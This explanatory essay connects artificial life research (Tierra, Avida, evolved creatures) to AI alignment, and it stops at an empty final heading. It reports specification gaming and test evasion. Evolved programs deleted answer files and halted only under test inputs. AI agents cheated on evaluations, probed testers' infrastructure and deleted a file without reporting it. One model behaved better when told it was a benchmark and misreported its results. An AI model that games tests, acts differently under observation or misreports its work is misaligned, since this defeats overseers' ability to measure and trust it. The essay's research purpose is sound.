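# What artificial life research can contribute to AI alignment

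## What artificial life and AI alignment each study

Artificial life, or alife, is the study of life and lifelike processes by building them in software, robots or chemistry. Its researchers want to know what life is and how complexity arises. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The two fields developed separately, but both deal with systems whose behavior nobody specified in detail.

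### Life as it could be

Alife became a field in September 1987, when the American computer scientist Christopher Langton organized a workshop at Los Alamos that drew about 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and others. Langton argued that it is hard to tell which features any living thing must have and which are accidents of Earth's history, because every organism known to biologists uses the same carbon chemistry and shares a common descent. Without alien life to study, the remaining option was to create new forms of life. Langton's *A New Definition of Artificial Life* reprints the 1987 manifesto, which places life as we know it within a larger picture of "life-as-it-could-be", a phrase that became the field's motto.

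Biologists have usually started from the organism and worked down through organs and cells to molecules. Langton proposed working in the opposite direction: start with many simple parts, give each a few rules, let them interact and watch what the whole does. In boids, a simulation of flocking, each simulated bird reacts only to the birds near it, and a flock forms without a leader. Langton calls this emergent behavior.

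*Artificial life* (Gershenson and Čejková, 2021) divides the field into three branches. "Soft" alife uses simulations and other software, and it includes most of the field's models because software models are the easiest to build. "Hard" alife uses robots, which must work despite gravity, inertia and imperfect parts. "Wet" alife uses chemicals, for example to make protocells, which are simple particles that move, change shape or exchange molecules as living cells do. In 2021 nobody had yet made an artificial cell that could produce and maintain itself. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) proposes a fourth branch, in which the interacting parts are AI agents built on language models.

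Engineers usually begin with a target, even when they borrow from evolution. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke give the standard recipe for a genetic algorithm: create random candidate solutions, score each one with a fitness function, select mainly the better ones, vary them at random, and repeat until one is good enough. The algorithm copies the candidates, rather than the candidates copying themselves, and a person decides beforehand what counts as good. Thomas Ray, who wrote the artificial life system Tierra, thought this was a crippling restriction. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he complained that organisms given a ready-made score "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". He wanted programs that copied themselves and survived or died depending on how well they did it.

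### How a digital organism works

Ray built Tierra at the University of Delaware in the early 1990s. It is a virtual computer with its own small machine language, so the programs inside it cannot run on a real machine or escape to one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. An earlier system by Steen Rasmussen had collapsed because its programs kept copying code into one another until none could reproduce. Tierra avoids this by giving each program a block of memory that no other program can overwrite. Other programs can still read and run the code in that block, and parasites soon exploited this.

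Ray put a single handwritten program into the soup. It was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. The program searches memory for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves an empty block of that length, copies itself across one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as a separate program with its own processor.

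All the programs take turns on the real processor, in small slices of time. Once memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, roughly oldest first, though programs that make more errors move up the queue and are deleted sooner. Tierra deliberately makes copying unreliable by flipping a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

These rules are enough for natural selection, which needs four things:

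- replication: programs make copies of themselves;
- heredity: the copies resemble their parents;
- variation: some copies differ;
- selection: some of the differences affect how many copies a program leaves.

After its first copy, Ray's ancestor program needs 813 processor steps for each further copy, or about ten steps per instruction. Suppose a copying error leads one program to miscalculate its length and produce an offspring of only 60 instructions that can still copy itself. At the same rate, the offspring needs about 610 steps per copy. If every program gets equal slices of time, then after 2,440 steps each, the short line has doubled four times and the long line three times, giving 16 short programs and 8 long ones if none have died. The short programs pass their length on to their offspring, so once memory fills up and the reaper starts removing programs, most of the programs in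 the soup are soon short.

Ray did see genomes shrink in this way. The pressure came from giving every program in Tierra an equal slice of processor time, not from a score that favored short programs. When Ray made the slices proportional to program length, short programs lost their advantage. When he gave long programs an even larger share, genomes in one run grew past 23,000 instructions. So the experimenter still strongly influences what evolves, but does so through the rules of the simulated world, whose consequences are harder to foresee.

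Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began in 1993, partly brings back a score. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) calls it the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Each organism has its own memory and virtual processor, and in most experiments it cannot read its neighbors' code. Organisms must still copy themselves, with errors, and compete for room, because the world has a fixed number of cells and a newborn usually displaces an existing organism. The experimenter also lists logic functions to reward. If an organism takes in numbers and outputs the correct result for a listed function, it and its offspring run faster after its next division.

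*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known Avida experiment, which rewarded nine such functions. Each multiplied an organism's speed by 2 to the power n, where n is the smallest number of elementary "nand" operations that can produce the function. NOT, which reverses every bit, needs one operation, so it doubled the speed. EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and marks each position where they agree, needs five, so it multiplied the speed by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times as fast as one of equal length that performed none.

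The reward is enormous, but it depends only on an organism's output. Avida does not check how the organism produced it, and Ofria and Wilke remark that the methods that evolved were varied and sometimes surprising. The reward also does not settle which organisms win, because extra instructions take time to run and copy. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers do not assign fitness in Avida but can only measure it from how organisms fare. Avida therefore sits somewhere between a genetic algorithm and Tierra, because people specify which outputs to reward and self-copying programs evolve their own ways of producing them.

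### Open-endedness

Ray wanted not just short programs but a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms in the fossil record. Alife researchers call the property he was after open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed end point. Life on Earth is the usual example. Gershenson and Čejková describe open-ended evolution as perhaps one of the greatest challenges for soft alife, and add that nobody had solved any of the 14 open problems that a group of alife researchers listed in 2000.

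Researchers disagree about whether any program has achieved open-ended evolution. Ray wrote that Tierra's communities showed it, and Ofria and Wilke described evolution in digital organisms in the same terms. But in Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, program length jumped from around 80 instructions to between 400 and 800, and he had not seen it leave that range. Later researchers mostly treat open-ended evolution as an unmet goal. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) still lists it as a central aim of the field.

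Open-endedness is hard to measure partly because researchers have to choose a measure before they see what the system produces. *TerraLingua* (2026) argues that most definitions require them to name in advance the entities and dimensions they will track, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions that nobody could fully anticipate. For instance, a researcher tallying only genome lengths in Tierra would have recorded its first parasite as one more length, without detecting that a new way of living had appeared. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) accepts that truly open-ended behavior will move outside any predefined measure, and focuses instead on the mechanisms that might sustain novelty.

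The existing measures have narrower faults. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some make sense only inside Avida, so they can't be used to compare it with other systems. Measures based on neural networks effectively steer a search toward novelty, but they are black boxes. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) found that open-endedness still had no rigorous definition and proposed one, under which a system is open-ended only if useful information about its environment never runs out, so that performance can keep improving. This definition suits a learning agent better than a soup of self-copying programs, which may have no agreed measure of performance.

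Gershenson and Čejková conjectured that open-endedness is hard to achieve because of the nature of programs. A formal system cannot change its own axioms, and endless novelty may require doing so. They also wondered whether the same limits held back AI in general, citing robots that could do only the tasks people designed them for. The breadth of AI systems since 2021 makes this second suggestion look weaker.

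A better-supported explanation concerns goals. Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, argues that a predefined objective can be counterproductive because the path to a complex result often includes steps that seem to lead away from it. The Avida experiment provides unusually clean evidence. Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with a reward for EQU alone, and none evolved it. Of 50 populations that were also rewarded for eight simpler functions, 23 evolved EQU. In three of those 23, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful when it occurred, and EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation. However, the researchers chose the intermediate rewards, so the experiment supports rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final target, not eliminating rewards.

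### What alignment means

About a decade after the workshop, Langton returned to his definition and wrote that a thing people assemble from parts gets its purpose from them, while a living thing's offspring has a purpose of its own. He expected that people would one day build machines that reproduce and evolve, and that these machines would come to have their own purposes. That would be a triumph for artificial life research, but it is close to the problem that alignment research is trying to solve.

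The alignment problem can arise in machines that do not reproduce. Engineers train a modern neural network rather than writing its behavior by hand. They choose a score and a training procedure that adjusts the network's numerical settings to improve that score. The score may not match what people want, and the system may learn to pursue something other than the score.

A system can fail because its score was badly chosen. Cisneros gives the example of a walking robot that should not fall as it moves through its surroundings. No practical formula captures this goal, because whether the robot falls depends on the terrain and on whether all its legs work. A designer might settle for a substitute, such as a reward for keeping the robot's head off the ground, but a robot that never takes a step earns that reward in full. Scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose is called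 specification gaming. It requires no cunning, because a search process keeps whatever scores well. If standing still is the easiest way to score well, the search is likely to find it.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its score measures the right thing. For example, a warehouse robot might be rewarded in training for bringing parcels to the loading bay, which is what its owners want. If the bay is the brightest spot in the building in every training run, the robot may learn to carry parcels either to the bay or toward bright light, since both goals earn the same reward in training. If the brightest light is later moved elsewhere, a robot that learned to follow light will take the parcels there instead of to the bay.

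Alignment researchers often call a wrong score a failure of outer alignment and a wrongly learned goal a failure of inner alignment. The two need different remedies. Specification gaming usually happens during training, where an attentive person can see the motionless robot and write a better score. A better score would not fix the warehouse robot, because its score was already right and it made no mistakes in training. Its designers would need more varied training or some way to find out what it had learned. Tierra and Avida are much more clearly relevant to wrong scores than to wrongly learned goals, since it is doubtful that a program of 80 instructions has anything that could count as a mistaken goal.

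Researchers disagree about what alife can add to alignment. The most modest view is that it provides evidence from decades of experiments in which evolved solutions scored well in ways the experimenters did not want. Some researchers go further and argue that AI systems built to keep innovating need their own safety science, which should start from alife's long effort to achieve open-endedness. Some also see a warning in Tierra that AI systems that copy themselves, vary and compete could come under natural selection whatever their developers intended. Theorists of agency hope alife can help them tell whether a system has goals, and which ones. A smaller group would change the aim of alignment from control to mutual dependence between people and machines. Skeptics reply that self-copying programs have too little in common with trained neural networks for alife to be of much use.

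## Digital evolution as evidence of how objectives go wrong

The modest case for alife's relevance rests on things that went wrong in its experiments, often long before alignment became a field. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the main record of them. It collects first-hand stories about evolved programs and robots that did something their makers had not expected. The organizers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and kept 32, whose contributors became co-authors.

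The collection covers self-copying programs, like those in Tierra and Avida, and the evolutionary algorithms that engineers use to design things such as robot controllers and lenses. In some stories, the fitness function did not match the researcher's goal. In others, the evolved solutions exploited a bug in the simulator. The rest are less relevant to alignment. They describe evolution doing better than anyone had hoped, or producing something that resembles a living organism.

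Stories like these can show that a failure is possible and explain how it came about, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Contributors sent in what they remembered and found striking, the organizers picked the "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the stories that such surprises are common. That is plausible, but the survey of practitioners they propose as future work would provide much better evidence.

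Alife researchers encountered these failures early, several of them in the 1990s, but they usually fixed the problem, reran the experiment and published the run that worked. Most of the stories therefore circulated only by word of mouth until 2018. By then AI safety researchers had examples of their own and a name for the problem, reward hacking.

### High scores for the wrong behavior

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached during the test. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, though, it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its center of gravity was already high.

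Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures, which were extremely tall, appeared to jump nearly ten times as well as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A creature that jumps well will do well on either of Krcah's scores, but a creature can also score well without jumping, and a body that falls over is much easier to evolve than one that jumps.

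Karl Sims had run into the same problem in 1994. He rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate program by the number of tests it passed. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect marks to every program in the population.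 When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

The program that returned an empty list passed because the tests didn't rule out that output, whereas the one that deleted the files damaged the scoring itself. The difference matters for alignment because after the deletion, a high score gave no information about any program in the population.

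Sometimes the score is reasonable but the simulated world is flawed. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much force on the plane, the cable or the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

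Selection can also favor traits that have nothing to do with the score. Some researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting this to improve the results. Instead, mutation disappeared, although nothing in the score rewarded a lower mutation rate. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage that mutates less does better in the short run, even though the population loses its ability to improve.

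Researchers eventually fixed most of these problems, usually after someone became suspicious and looked closely. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to check their evolved solutions regularly and to look for loopholes as an adversary would. That advice works as long as a system behaves the same way when it is being inspected as when it isn't.

### Avida organisms that stopped replicating during tests

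Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism can prosper by copying itself faster or by having a genome that mutations rarely damage. In Avida, organisms copy themselves faster by performing the rewarded logic functions. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation on its own, so he tried to stop the organisms from getting any faster.

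He set up Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred, put the mutant in an isolated test environment, and measure how quickly it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. Replication rates should therefore never have risen, but after holding steady for a while, they started to climb.

The cue was the numbers that organisms receive as input. These varied at random in the main environment, but Ofria had been feeding the test environment the same numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The test therefore measured no replication, and the mutant passed as no faster than its parent. Back in the main environment, where the numbers were different, it copied itself at full speed.

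No organism needed to plan this, because Ofria's test removed every improvement it could detect and left the rest to spread. Suppose 1,000 mutants are all faster than their parents, and one of them happens to halt on the test numbers. The system deletes the other 999. The survivor has an advantage over the rest of the population and passes both its speed and its halting on to its offspring.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the main one, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used the random inputs to randomize whether they performed the functions that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster in the main environment. The system tested an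 organism only when a mutation occurred, so it never tested exact copies of one that had passed.

Repeating the test would have made this harder. An organism that speeds up half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent tests. But one that speeds up only one time in 20 still has about a 60 percent chance of passing all ten, although it gains less because it speeds up less often.

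Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring organisms in the main environment. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism as soon as it replicated faster than its ancestors. There was no longer a separate test to recognize, and an organism could not benefit from extra speed without that speed being measured. However, faster organisms had to appear in the population before they could be removed. That is harmless in Avida, but it would be a serious drawback for a system whose first failure in the real world could do lasting damage.

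The evidence for this case is Ofria's own account. He published it 17 years after the study and did not say how many populations evolved the trick. The case still shows that a test can cause organisms to evolve ways to evade it, even when they are simple programs with no understanding of what a test is.

### Goals that evolve

These stories are mainly about wrong scores, which are a problem of outer alignment. An early alife experiment dealt with something closer to inner alignment. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents that inherited a sense of what was good for them and used it to learn how to behave.

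The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to escape, trees to shelter in and walls to bump into. When an agent had stored enough energy, it cloned itself with mutations or mated with a nearby agent, according to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*. An agent died when it ran out of energy or health. Nobody scored the agents, so a trait spread only if it helped them survive and reproduce.

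Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move, and the evaluation network turned the same information into a single number rating the agent's situation. Agents inherited the starting settings of both networks, but only the action network changed during life. The reward for a move was the evaluation after it minus the evaluation before it, so learning made an agent more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the evaluation rose and less likely if it fell.

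Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and published its full settings, so readers can follow a single step. In their version, an agent's signal from a plant is about 0.67 when the plant is three cells away and 0.83 when it is two cells away. Suppose the evaluation network multiplies this signal by 2. When the agent moves from three cells away to two, its evaluation rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so it learns to approach plants. If the network instead multiplies the signal by -2, the same move lowers the evaluation by the same amount, and the agent learns to walk away from food. The second agent learns as well as the first, but it starves and its evaluation network is lost.

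Ackley and Littman compared populations of agents that both learned and evolved with populations that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random networks, or moved at random. The populations that did both outlasted the others, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. However, the original paper gave no learning rates, variances or statistical tests, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the differences were.

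Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each condition, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps if any agents were still alive. With neural networks like the original ones, they obtained these results:

| Condition | Average survival, in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
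| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The ranking agrees with what is known of the 1991 results, but adding evolution to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps, and evolution without learning did worse than random movement. This may be partly because 2,000 steps leave little time for evolution to act. The design of the agents mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved.

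The findings most relevant to alignment come from Ackley and Littman's much longer runs, which lasted more than three million steps. Early on, agents had to learn useful behavior, such as approaching plants, and the inherited evaluation network guided that learning. Over many generations, selection favored agents that were born with more of this behavior. Biologists call this gradual shift from learned to innate behavior the Baldwin effect.

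Once the right behavior was innate, mutations could damage the evaluation network without doing the agent much harm, because its inborn habits kept it alive. Ackley and Littman called this "shielding", since a good action network protects a bad evaluation network from natural selection.

An observer could mistake a shielded agent's sensible behavior for evidence of sensible goals, and the population's success would not reveal the mistake. Problems would start if the world changed and the agents had to learn again, because the damaged evaluations would then guide their learning. The warehouse robot that followed light had learned the wrong goal in training. Ackley and Littman's agents suggest that a system can also start with a good goal and lose it, as long as its habits remain good.

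This result is only suggestive. The networks were tiny. The two researchers also built the separation between evaluating and acting into every agent, whereas a modern language model has no part labeled as its goals. The 2026 trials were far too short to check for either the Baldwin effect or shielding. Results from evolution also may not carry over to networks trained by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all current AI systems.

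### How the cases reached AI safety

Lehman and colleagues connected their work to alignment themselves, presenting their misspecified fitness functions as concrete evidence that it is hard to foresee what an incentive scheme will encourage. They suggested that people designing rewards for AI could use digital evolution to train their intuitions. Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley were well placed to reach those people because they were working at Uber's AI laboratory.

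The stories reached a wider audience through Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. In April 2018, the month after the collection appeared, she published a list of specification gaming examples that included many of its cases. The list also covered agents trained by reinforcement learning, so Sims's toppling creatures appeared alongside a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. If evolved creatures and trained agents fail in the same way, the likely cause is what they have in common, strong optimization of a flawed score. The alife collection alone could not support this inference. Krakovna invited readers to send in more cases, and by 2020 the list had about 60.

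Alife researchers Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) also cited the 2018 collection, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, as evidence that people can write fitness functions that look sensible and still get undesirable results. By then, the examples were a standard way to explain the problem to newcomers.

### From anecdotes to failure rates

A skeptic can accept every one of these stories and still doubt that they matter much, because they don't show how often objectives fail. Krcah reports that motionless towers appeared "occasionally", which could mean three runs in a thousand, a nuisance, or three in ten, a serious flaw in his method. Krakovna's list doesn't show the failure rate either, because people submit failures but not the many cases in which a score worked.

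The objection is correct, but it applies to how researchers reported these cases, not to digital evolution as a method. Researchers can easily rerun an evolving population thousands of times, as the rebuilt Ackley-Littman world shows, so they could measure how often a given fitness function fails. That rate would be of little use for predicting failures in any other system, such as how often a language model cheats. But researchers can look for the same kinds of failure elsewhere, for example damage to the scoring process or behavior that changes during a test.

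Researchers now have failure rates for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a high of 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

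These figures show that current models differ enormously and that the best of them rarely cheat in this test. Results from other tests are less reassuring. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system without breaking the rules of the exercise. It reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal. In one exercise, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

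The comparison with evolved creatures is weaker here because AISI's models had written rules. Krcah's creatures were never told that falling over did not count, and they could not have understood such a rule. Some of AISI's models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterward, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Writing a better rule is therefore not enough for these models, although writing a better score was often enough for evolved programs.

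Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how much instructions reduce cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the test's own infrastructure. Krcah's second score similarly closed one loophole and moved the problem to another.

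Earlier audits of similar tasks had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs from one cybersecurity benchmark, and another group found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The rates differ partly because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failed attempts, while Kouremetis's is a share of successes. The audits also covered different models and used different detection methods, and NIST cautions that its figures include only what its own tool detected. Even a carefully measured rate therefore depends on the test as much as on the model.

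How often agents cheat also depends on what they have already seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. Other agents can still copy a rejected cheat if it stays in a shared record, whereas deleting an organism in Ofria's system also removed its trick.

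### Models that recognize tests

All these rates reflect ordinary use only if models behave the same way in tests. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that this can no longer be assumed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate dropped to 7 percent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1.

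This looks very much like Ofria's organisms, which behaved acceptably when they received the test's inputs and differently otherwise. But the model may instead have taken the added line as a hint that somebody cared how it did the task. Kouremetis got a drop of about the same size by asking models not to cheat. peralice's experiment cannot show whether the model was hiding its cheating or responding to a hint. It also covered only one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

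Another of peralice's observations is harder to dismiss. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 percent of runs on a broader set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, against roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice thought the automatic graders were wrong about even that 10 percent, because the model's descriptions of its work looked honest, but then found that the numbers in the descriptions did not match those in its code. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended weakness in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A low score on tests for cheating may therefore partly reflect how easily a model can tell that they are tests.

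Ofria solved his version of the problem by dropping the separate test and measuring organisms where they lived. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to study them in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The collection is much larger than the set of 2018 anecdotes but less reliable, because a language model sorted the reports and nobody verified them. It labels 217 of the reports, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. That is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without prompting a complaint or how often they cheated unnoticed.

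## Open-ended AI and the case for its own safety research

Krcah knew he wanted a creature that jumps, but he had difficulty writing a score for jumping. A researcher who wants a system to keep inventing new things can't write a score for those inventions, because nobody has thought of them yet. Ecoffet and colleagues argued in 2020 that such open-ended systems pose their own safety problems. They thought alife had much to offer on these problems, since its researchers had spent years studying how creative algorithms surprise their makers.

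Ecoffet and colleagues write about open-ended search, which covers any algorithm, evolutionary or not, that people build to keep innovating instead of reaching one set goal. In 2020 it was mostly a prospect. Machine learning researchers had begun to automate parts of their own work, such as the design of neural networks, and Ecoffet and colleagues saw a program that runs its own AI research as the logical, if ambitious, end of that trend. Such a program would have to do more than maximize a score, because it would need to pursue ideas before their value was clear. Deep neural networks, for example, were an idea whose value most of the field did not see for many years.

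### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, including the usually unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. Explicit incentives are what the search process rewards, and agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. In Tierra, for example, Ray hoped for a digital Cambrian explosion, but his rules rewarded only survival and copying. The evaluation network that each of Ackley and Littman's agents inherited is an example of agent incentives.

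In a directed search, the explicit incentive roughly measures the goal, as when height is used to measure jumping. In an open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce what the experimenter wants. Someone who hopes for intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, because intelligence evolved that way on Earth. But that rule doesn't directly reward intelligence, and many species have done well under it without a brain.

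This indirectness makes mistakes hard to correct. When Krcah saw motionless towers, he changed how the creatures were scored and could see the effect in the next run. In an open-ended search, the experimenter can change only the rules of competition or the environment, and the effect on any one agent depends on how all the others respond. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter's role to regulating an economy or allocating research funds. Mistakes are also harder to notice. A creature evolved to jump has clearly failed if it doesn't jump, but when a system is meant to surprise people, an unexpected result may be what they wanted.

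An agent's incentives could also work well in the simulation where it evolved but cause problems after its release. Hunger, for example, made human ancestors eat enough to survive, but it has not adjusted to a more plentiful food supply. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

Stricter control might narrow these gaps, but it could also slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists work on whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may share. The second society would probably make much slower progress, but the first might also publish better ways to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk,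 and they offer few confident recommendations.

### The human escape from evolution's incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues think it turned out well that humans came to pursue things other than what evolution rewarded, although most alignment researchers count it as a failure when an agent departs in this way from what its training rewarded. They treat biological evolution as if it had been a project to create beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was reproduction, but the people it produced use birth control, question their own desires and care about things like love, justice and creativity. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would discard most of that as waste. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans stopped following the incentive that shaped them.

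If that is right, binding an agent tightly to its objective may be the wrong aim. In a standard AI safety thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is making paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips, although it understands that the goal is trivial. Safety researchers usually conclude that such a machine needs an objective that captures everything people care about. Ecoffet and colleagues raise the possibility that agents that can outgrow their initial incentives are sometimes better.

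Humans are biased judges of the human case, because any agent that abandoned its makers' incentives would probably approve of having done so, given the values it ended up with. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a disaster, and people who build AI are in the designer's position. Ecoffet and colleagues avoid this result only by stipulating that the designer wanted beneficial intelligence all along.

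Even with that stipulation, the example shows only that agents can get closer to the ideal objective by abandoning the explicit incentives, and gives no reason to expect that they will. Obesity and addiction are also departures from reproductive success, and nobody regards them as progress. Intelligence does not guarantee a good outcome either. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a machine could probably recognize its goal as trivial and pursue it anyway. A good outcome would be more likely if there were moral truths that any rational agent could discover, but philosophers disagree about whether there are.

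*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same history as a warning. Humans crave sugar rather than reproductive fitness, and an open-ended AI system might likewise develop drives that its designers never intended. Human evolution is a single case, so it cannot show which outcome is more common, and whether it is a fair model for AI training is disputed. A narrower version of the claim holds up better. When the explicit incentives are only a crude guess, an agent is not safe just because it follows them faithfully, so designers have to find out what their agents actually pursue.

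### Experiments on control

Ecoffet and colleagues did not know whether anyone could control an open-ended search, so they proposed ways to find out. Some evidence already exists in biology. People bred dogs from wolves, and one experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so breeders can reshape creatures that have already evolved. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were supposed to solve.

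Several of the proposed experiments could run in an ordinary alife system. In one, a controlling program receives an exact description of the desired outcome and learns which incentives to set to get it. Success would show that a search can be steered, although somebody would still have to write the exact description. Another experiment tests selective discovery, the paper's term for finding good solutions in some categories without ever producing one in a forbidden category. In a simpler version, the search has to find as many different robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. Ofria's final method in Avida would fail a test like this, because fast organisms had to appear before he could remove them.

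Other proposals concern what the search produces. An open-ended search might produce new kinds of neural network, and people would need automatic ways to interpret them, given that neuroscientists have not fully reverse-engineered the human brain after generations of work. Agents will also mostly evolve in simulation, because running the search in the real world costs too much, and they may fail outside the simulation. Researchers could study that problem cheaply by evolving agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one.

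### How repeatable digital evolution is

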